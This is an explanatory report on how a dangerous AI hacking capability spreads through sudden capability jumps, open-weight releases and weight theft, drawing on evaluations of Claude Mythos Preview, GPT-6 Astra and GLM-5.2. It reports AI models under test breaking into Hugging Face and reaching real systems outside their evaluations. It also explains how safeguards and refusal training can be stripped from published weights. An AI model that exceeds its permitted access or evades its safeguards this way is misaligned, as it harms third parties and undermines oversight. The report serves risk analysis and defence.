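# Societal shocks from sudden AI capability gains, open-weight releases and model weight theft

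## Three ways a dangerous AI capability can spread suddenly

Some abilities of AI models are as useful to attackers as to anyone else. A model that finds software flaws can help a company fix its products or help a criminal break into them. A model that understands biology well can assist a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to make a weapon. It therefore matters who can use such models and how quickly that group grows. If a dangerous capability spreads over many years, software makers, hospitals and governments have time to prepare. Three events can make it spread much faster: a developer trains a model far better at attack than its last one, a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, or somebody steals weights that the developer meant to keep private.

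### Weights and safeguards

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. Copying the weights costs next to nothing by comparison, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

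With a *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights, run them and change them. SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes one example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still run and retrain it, which is all that misuse requires. Licence terms are a weak barrier. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* notes allegations that Chinese military users used them anyway.

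*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use of a model. Some run on the developer's systems, such as filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for suspicious use. These no longer apply once a copy of the weights runs on someone else's machine. Another safeguard, refusal training, teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so a copy keeps them, but a user can undo them with a little further training on harmful examples.

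Monitoring lets a developer detect misuse and cut off access. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer this way. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards of an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Bengio and colleagues are more measured, writing that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards and that the worry is the highly motivated few.

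### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Most evidence so far on AI models that can help attackers concerns software. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, for instance to read private files. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the program's maintainers do not know about and so have not fixed. An *exploit* is working code that uses a vulnerability to do what the attacker wants. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a model may be good at the first and poor at the second.

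A *patch*, the maintainers' correction of a flaw, protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. This can take a long time in a hospital or a power company where machines cannot easily be stopped. Defenders and attackers search for the same flaws, so a model that helps one side will usually help the other, but the two sides have different amounts of work left after they find a flaw.

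### The three events

The first event is a *sudden gain*, in which a developer finishes a model and finds that it can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. At that point, very few people have access to the capability. The developer can test the model, add safeguards, limit access to chosen customers, or withhold the model. Anthropic gave only chosen customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

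The second event is the *publication of weights*. Developers do this openly and usually for ordinary reasons, since open-weight models are cheap to use and easy to adapt. Publication can't be reversed; as Özcan and colleagues put it, open-weight models "come with no undo button". A hosting site can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but copies stored or reposted elsewhere survive. The developer also can't repair a weak safeguard for all users at once, as it could with a closed model, and can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

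The third way is *theft of weights*. A thief gets the same weights that an open release would have provided, but the developer never prepared the model for release, so precautions that a careful open-weight developer might take beforehand, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, may be missing. The public may also never hear of the theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a successful thief has every reason to stay quiet and a company may not notice that a copy exists. On the difficulty of theft, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that places both companies at or just below the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify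 the report.

| | Sudden gain at a developer | Publication of weights | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains the capability** | The developer, then the customers it admits | Anyone with suitable hardware | The thief, and anyone to whom the thief passes the file |
| **Warning** | Some, if the developer tests the model before release | Often some, because a closed model has usually shown the capability earlier; the release itself may come without notice | None |
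| **Do safeguards survive?** | Yes, although users sometimes get round them | Filters, account checks and monitoring do not; refusal training lasts until someone removes it | As with publication, and the developer has made no preparations |
| **Can anyone reverse it?** | In part: the developer can restrict or withdraw access, but cannot stop rivals from catching up | No | Almost certainly not |
| **Does anyone outside know?** | Only what the developer discloses | Everyone knows of the release; hardly anyone can see the later use | Possibly nobody, the developer included |

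Real cases don't always fit neatly into one of these three categories. At least one group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The group used the model without having its weights, and a developer can shut off such access once it finds out. A thief can also post stolen weights online, making them available to anyone, as an open-weight release would. A rival can copy part of a closed model's ability without breaking into anything by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a method called *distillation*.

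### The adaptation buffer

None of these events would matter much if society could keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for good. Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that it cannot, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, even as training the world's best model gets more expensive. By her account, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

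For comparison, Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium, and at lower enrichment, every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Helping a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of ability in this sense, so she expects attempts to lock it away permanently to fail in the same way.

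Toner calls the delay that remains the *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare before the capability is widely available. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by postponing its end, for example by keeping the newest models closed for a while, or they can start it earlier by forecasting a capability before it arrives. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help of that kind.

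Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, places the start a little later, at the first demonstration of the capability, which is the more common usage. A good forecast gives people the time between the two starting points to prepare. A gain that nobody foresaw is harmful partly because nobody used that time.

After a sudden gain by one developer, defenders have a limited time to prepare before others have the same capability. After Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media UK. Publishing a model's weights ends this preparation time by giving everyone the capability on the same day. Theft gives it early to the thief alone, while defenders who have not heard of the theft keep working towards the later date.

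Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. She also mentions a fourth possibility, that someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because the weights would have spread before anyone knew what they could do.

Even if defenders always have the newest models, they still need time for slower work, much of which involves no AI, such as training utility staff, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to restore services after a large attack. Toner grants that using the newest models against weaker ones can work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one part of using the buffer well. But Lawfare notes that the delay also keeps beneficial uses from the public for longer and makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers claim about their models.

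### How long society is exposed

In all three events, exposure to possible harm lasts from the day attackers have the capability (*A*) until the day defences are in place (*D*). That is *D* − *A* days, or zero if defences come first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer finds on day 0 that its new model can break into a type of software that many hospitals use. Defenders start work that day and need 300 days to write the fixes and get them installed. On day 200, another company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. For the next 100 days, anyone can use those weights to attack hospitals that have not yet installed the fixes.

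If someone also steals the model on day 50, the defenders are exposed to the thief for 250 days, and for the first 150 of them they may believe that nobody hostile has the capability. Finishing the work in 180 days would eliminate the general exposure but leave 130 days of exposure to the thief. A forecast can shorten both exposures. If the defenders started the original 300 days of work 60 days before the model existed, they would finish on day 240, leaving 40 days of general exposure and 190 days of exposure to the thief.

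In practice *D* is a period rather than a single day. IAPS's policy analysis *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes many systems that remain unpatched for months or years, so exposure fades slowly and unevenly. Better AI does not automatically make *D* earlier. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reviewed the months after Claude Mythos Preview appeared and found that the new models had helped people find more flaws, and find them faster, but had not sped up repair. If that pattern holds, each new model will make *A* earlier and leave *D* roughly where it was.

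The rule measures only time, and an attacker who has the capability still needs a motive, a target and some competence to cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)*, an analysis of how AI risks could unfold, makes a related comparison between the interval separating consequential new capabilities (τ_AI) and the time needed to assess and respond to them (τ_response). When τ_AI < τ_response, new capabilities arrive faster than people can respond to them. Even then, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may delay deployment until better controls are ready. A long exposure therefore doesn't prove that there is no protection, but it is a reason to look closely at what protection exists.

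### What counts as a shock

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that new technologies regularly bring new dangers and that society typically adapts to them over time. A *shock* from any of these three events is harm or disruption that arrives faster than institutions can adjust. It can spread beyond where it started. Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

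Costly precautions taken in a hurry can also be a shock, even before any known attack. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Their joint statement said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds*, a report by Matishak and Martin (2026) for the news site The Record. On the same day, the NSA told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum* encryption, which is meant to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA lists encryption methods to find and remove, including some that protect ordinary websites, but does not claim that anyone has broken them.

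The work takes time and money. Some of it requires new hardware, and the NSA wants owners to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. As recently as June, a presidential order gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the new urgency comes from AI, because the agencies did not describe the discoveries and the NSA also cited progress in quantum computing as a reason.

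The exposure rule also fits encryption poorly. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Better encryption protects what people send after they install it, but not copies that adversaries took years before. For that material *D* never arrives, and an agency that waits for proof of an attack will act too late. This is the best argument for taking precautions early. The argument against is that a precaution can be premature or aimed at the wrong weakness, and that it takes money and staff from other work.

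## How a model's ability to attack can jump

A model's ability to attack sometimes jumps, even though broad measures of AI progress usually rise steadily. A developer can train a model that is moderately better than its last one at most things, and then find that it completes attacks at which the earlier model almost always failed. These jumps make it hard for defenders to plan for *A*, the day attackers first have a capability.

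### Hacking skill comes with general skill

Finding a flaw in a program requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing where its author went wrong, running the program to check the guess, and trying again if it was wrong. Ordinary programming takes much the same skills, so a developer that trains a model to program better may also make it better at attacking software.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects that the main cause was explicit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. He doubts that it was a research breakthrough or larger-scale training on text.

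If Anthropic is right, any good enough programming model will also be good at cyberattacks, whether or not its developer intends it. If Beren is right, developers have more choice about what to train, but a rival could also pursue the same gain on purpose. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because Anthropic has not published its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level on several tests within weeks, which fits either account.

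### Long attacks and small errors

Taking over a company's network requires many steps, such as mapping the machines, getting into one, and moving to others. Failure at any step can end the attack. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attack of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attacks (0.9³² ≈ 0.03), and one that got each right 98% of the time would finish about 52%. Cutting the error rate per step to a fifth would therefore make a model succeed about fifteen times as often.

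| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 82% | 52% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Real attacks can succeed more or less often than this formula predicts. A model that notices a failure can often try again. If each try has an independent 90% chance of success, allowing two tries per step raises the success rate for each step to 99% and the chance of finishing all 32 steps from 3% to 72%. Learning to recover from mistakes can therefore matter as much as making fewer of them. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model cannot do one step, every attempt will fail, however good the model is at the rest. When a later model learns that step, the success rate can jump from zero.

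### Getting more out of the same model

What a model achieves also depends on the software around it, which developers call a *scaffold*. A scaffold lets the model run programs, read the results and keep working without a person typing each instruction. It can also run many copies of the model at once. In Anthropic's tests, copies searched different parts of a program for flaws, and a final copy checked whether the reported flaws were real and worth attention.

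Repetition matters because a search needs to succeed only once. If one run in 500 finds a serious flaw, a thousand runs have about an 86% chance of finding it at least once. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total cost of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

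Longer runs also help. Developers measure computing effort in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be moving. An attacker with a bigger budget or a better scaffold may therefore get more from a model than its testers did. This is one way a technique could strengthen models already in circulation, as Toner worries, and it would apply to every copy of their weights.

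### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's most cited test used flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found the flaws in version 147, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them in version 148. Anthropic then asked each model to write working exploits for them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 more attempts it got partway, gaining control of some of the processor's working memory.

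The target was a test program that imitated one part of Firefox. It lacked the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, and its other defenses. So none of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine. Carlini and colleagues report a separate case in which the model combined four browser flaws to get past the sandbox, but they withheld the details because attackers could still use the flaws.

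A second Anthropic test had models look for flaws from about 7,000 starting points across roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash at each starting point from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades, one at grade 3 and none above. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, more than twice as many as either of the other models, along with a handful at grades 3 and 4 and ten at grade 5.

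Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, so AISI's results carry more weight as an outside check. AISI's simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. If all steps were equally hard and each attempt stopped at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 may have finished none by chance, or because the later steps are harder.

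AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. By the formula above, per-step reliability only has to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% for the success rate to go from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. With only ten attempts, luck alone could explain a difference of this size. However, the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had never completed. Developers keep training a model after they first give it to testers, so a safety test of an early version can be out of date by the time customers get a later one.

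These networks were easier to attack because the model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The trend before and after Mythos Preview

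AISI also tracks progress with a set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Just over a third of these times come from timed attempts by experts, and the rest are experts' estimates. AISI then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

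The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from results on general software work by METR, a research non-profit. The similar pace gives some support to the idea that hacking skill rises with programming skill. AISI had much more trouble measuring the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could show that it was above the trend but not how far above.

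Later models have gone further. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) rates it as modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, was a bigger step. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested it on 226 challenges that used real software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, against 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days that Sol had missed. On Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

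On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder simulated network, described in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network, "Zero Energy", belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Security specialists reviewed its design, and AISI deliberately left no route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

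| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
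| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Few organisations have tested more models or watched the trend more closely. If AISI can be this wrong over a few months, defenders should not count on a forecast to tell them when *A* will be.

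Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several qualifications to this result. The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest patches. An error in AISI's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Part of the surprise may therefore come from the test being easier than its designers intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless thinks the models can probably do more than the results show, because they carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen in earlier tests.

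### Was the jump real?

Some security experts did not believe Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Security technologist Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The dispute is mainly about whether older models could already do most of the same things. If they could, there was less reason to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

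Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about the two halves of the claim. For writing exploits, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview estimate is rough, but even its low end is ahead of the trend.

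Many people thought the two models were equal because some early comparisons used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview. Other comparisons used tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would barely show. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. Newer and harder exploit-writing tests showed a difference between them.

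The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search for flaws also surged in those months, including up to $100 million in credits from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to let chosen defenders use the model first. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is suggestive, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

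The sceptics' best evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. This still saves human reviewers a lot of time. Anthropic seems to have been right about exploits but to have claimed more than the evidence supports about finding flaws.

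Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' claims, raised a different objection, that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on a general index of AI ability. The blogger Zvi partly agrees in *Claude Mythos #3*. He sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models. But he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself, and he thinks Mythos Preview crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability became dangerous. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also sees a threshold effect.

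Marcus's point is a good reply to the claim that Mythos Preview proves AI progress as a whole suddenly sped up, but it is a much weaker reply to the claim about hacking. A general index averages many subjects, so a large gain in one barely moves it. Even progress that is exactly on trend can take models from rarely finishing a long attack to often finishing it, as the 32-step calculation shows.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. They looked at tasks on which larger models seemed to gain an ability suddenly. In arithmetic, for instance, a model that gets most digits of a long answer right scores zero if only a perfect answer counts. When they gave partial credit, much of the sudden improvement became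 gradual.

The same effect appears in AISI's test. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps to Opus 4.6's 16, but in the same runs it completed the whole attack three times and Opus 4.6 never did. The gap between the two models varies even more in Anthropic's comparisons. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark where the task is mostly to crash a program through a known flaw. Epoch AI uses a revised 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap. On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 2. The tasks differ here as well as the scoring, since a crash is much easier to produce than a working exploit.

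The critics are right that a leap from near zero to frequent success does not prove that anything abrupt happened inside the model. The leap is still dangerous, because a network's owner is much worse off with an intruder who takes over everything than with one who gets two-thirds of the way, even if the two are almost equally skilled. The critics' argument is more useful as advice to forecasters, because partial progress can show up in tests before complete attacks do, and people who track only complete attacks will have less warning.

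### From a higher score to a stronger attacker

A higher score need not mean that attackers can do more, because tests often leave out obstacles that would stop a real attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on other measures but was no better at avoiding detection (52% against 51%). AISI's Zero Energy results do not show how well models avoid detection, because nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

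Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's report that attacks on a hardened network succeeded every time. But the two tests used different targets, and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened system would have. The safest reading is that the newest models can defeat good but incomplete defences, and nobody has yet shown publicly that they can defeat the best defences with a security team on guard.

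How much an attacker gains also depends on access. AISI ran its tests without the safeguards that customers would meet. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who uses the service may therefore gain much less than the model's raw capability suggests, at least until open-weight models catch up. However, models in AISI's own evaluations reached real systems outside the test, so a gain in capability can cause harm even before release.

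The skill an attack requires is another limit, but it is falling. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that in May 2026, early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still needed people to direct the models and check their work. But Anthropic had already seen engineers with no security training ask Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and find a working one the next morning. A tool that makes experts a little faster may matter less than one that lets many more people attempt an attack, and a benchmark score for the model alone doesn't measure this difference. Speed can also matter. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview cut the time needed to build exploits for newly disclosed flaws from weeks to hours.

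A newer model can help attackers even if its success rate is no higher. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but the typical successful run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. For the same money, an attacker with the newer model could attack about two and a half times as many networks, and a defender would have roughly a third as long to notice each intrusion.

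## What changes when a capable model's weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up control over who uses the model. How much this matters depends mostly on how capable the model is and whether any safeguards can keep working when anyone can change the weights.

### What people can do with their own copy

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists ordinary reasons to want a private copy of a model. A company can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to one task, and rely on a version that no provider will change or retire. Attackers have the same reasons, since they also want to keep their data private and don't want to lose a tool partway through an attack.

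Defenders have already benefited from this freedom. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where many developers publish their weights. Hugging Face would normally have investigated with commercial models, but these refused because examining a real attack means showing the model real attack code. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went 'rogue' and hacked another company*, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, which also kept the attacker's data inside the company.

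A published model may help attackers even before anyone removes its refusals. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and that publicly known tricks for getting round refusals made little difference. But the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. A stricter model would refuse to do this work for some attackers, but it would also refuse defenders who need it done to test their own products.

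Running a large model takes expensive hardware, which many people will have to rent, but an attack can still be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With Chinese open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 using GLM-5.2 and $1.19 using DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress of these models.

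### How far behind open-weight models are

The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers measure it by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the earlier closed model that scored about the same as the open-weight model, and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The newer estimate is based on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks, but on a 32-step network attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

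CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Across all subjects, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the general lag was about two months longer than the hacking lag. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a shorter general lag, averaging about three months on its broad index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

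| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
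| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

The lag seems to be longer for long attacks than for single tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats these network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for one step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

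These estimates also describe past progress, and AISI warned that they did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A shorter lag need not mean that open-weight developers are catching up in ability, because the lag could also shrink if the whole field were moving faster. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8). In 2025, AISI thought that doubling took eight months. At that pace, the old lag of 6 to 10 months meant tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long, which is nearly the same gap.

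But AISI may have underestimated the pace in 2025. If the length of tasks that models can complete was already doubling every 4.7 months, the old lag meant that the best closed models could complete tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as open-weight models could. In that case, open-weight developers have since narrowed the gap. Either way, defenders have less time to prepare.

In November 2026, Wired reported a newer comparison by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals built two simulated company networks. In the first test, a model had to break in through a public website, and in the second it had to compromise one company to reach another. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays the results, a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek open-weight model achieved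 73%. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

The gap between the models differed between the two tests. In the harder one, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall figures as averages of the two tests. If both counted equally, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier test, at about 78% to 75%. This fits AISI's finding that open-weight models fall further behind as attacks get longer. Vals counted objectives rather than complete takeovers, so a model that scored 73% might still rarely finish an attack. The reports compare DeepSeek with a current model rather than older ones, so they don't give its lag in months.

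### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

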